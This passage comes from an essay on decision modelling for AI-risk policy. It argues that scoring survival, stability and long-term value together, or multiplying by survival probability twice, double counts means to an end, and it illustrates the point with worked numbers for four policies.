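An earlier version of the model had a third outcome, "Transition Smoothness". According to the EA Crux Project's *Ultimate Outcomes*, it was dropped because turbulence is a pathway and not an endpoint. That is only partly right. A chaotic transition could make catastrophe more likely, but it could also cause a war that killed ten million people without threatening humanity's future. Those deaths would be bad in themselves, yet they would barely change either remaining outcome. A legislature using the model should add a separate objective for harm during the transition.

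The two outcomes also need more careful definitions. *Ultimate Outcomes* describes the long-term trajectory as the expected value of the future, while Cairn Wiki's *Long-term Trajectory*, which covers the same model, describes it as the expected quality of the world after the period of danger has passed. In the four-policy example, the expected value of the whole future is 0.20, and the expected value given survival is 0.25. The 0.20 already includes the 80% chance of survival (0.25 × 0.80), so multiplying it by 80% again would count the risk of catastrophe twice.

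Multiplying by the probability of survival twice is a mistake that favours policies that work by raising that probability. In the correct calculation, policy A adds 0.0075 in value and policy D adds 0.024, or 3.2 times as much. With the mistake, A's gain rises to about 0.012 and D's falls to about 0.019, so D looks only 1.6 times as good.

### Counting a means twice

Adding the outcomes together can do more damage. Someone who thinks all three matter might add up each policy's gains in survival, stability and value:

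| Policy | Sum of the three gains | Gain in expected value alone |
|---|---|---|
| C | 0.104 | −0.040 |
| B | 0.081 | 0.017 |
| A | 0.053 | 0.0075 |
| D | 0.024 | 0.024 |

The sum ranks C first and D last, whereas expected value ranks D first and C last. The sum counts survival three times, once on its own, once as part of the chance of a stable safe state, and once as part of the expected value. If long-run value is the only fundamental objective, survival and a stable safe state matter only as means to it, and a policy should get no extra credit for them.

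Garner and colleagues' four climate objectives also overlap. Climate damage and the cost of cutting emissions both reduce consumption, so the utility score already includes them. Showing all four side by side is helpful, but adding them up would count some losses twice.

A modeller can sometimes include both an outcome and a means to it without double counting. Keeney describes how American Express did this when it revised how it chose which potential customers to pursue. The company had ranked them by expected profit, but its market share had fallen for ten years in a row, so it decided to count market share too. Because a larger share was partly a means to profit, the company limited the profit objective to what customers' card use would earn over three years, and valued market share only for other effects, such as later profits and better terms with the shops that accepted its cards.

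An AI modeller could do something similar by scoring deaths and lost income up to 2050, plus the chance that the world is in a stable safe state in 2050. The stability score would stand for everything after that date. Its weight would have to exclude the lives that stability saves before 2050, because the model already counts those.

Survival can also matter apart from the future it makes possible, because extinction would kill everyone now alive. A modeller can account for those deaths alone by giving survival a separate value, *w*, on the same scale where the best feasible future is worth 1. Each policy's score is then its gain in expected value plus *w* times its gain in the probability of survival.

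| Value of survival for its own sake (*w*) | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Below 0.55 | D, work on values and the spread of power |
| 0.55 to about 4.8 | A, alignment research |
| Above about 4.8 | C, the repressive authority |

Alignment research comes first over a wide range of weights, although it doesn't come first on any of the three original outcomes. The case for C is weak even at the highest weights, because people now alive would also have to live under the authority. A modeller who values survival for their sake should also count how they would be treated.
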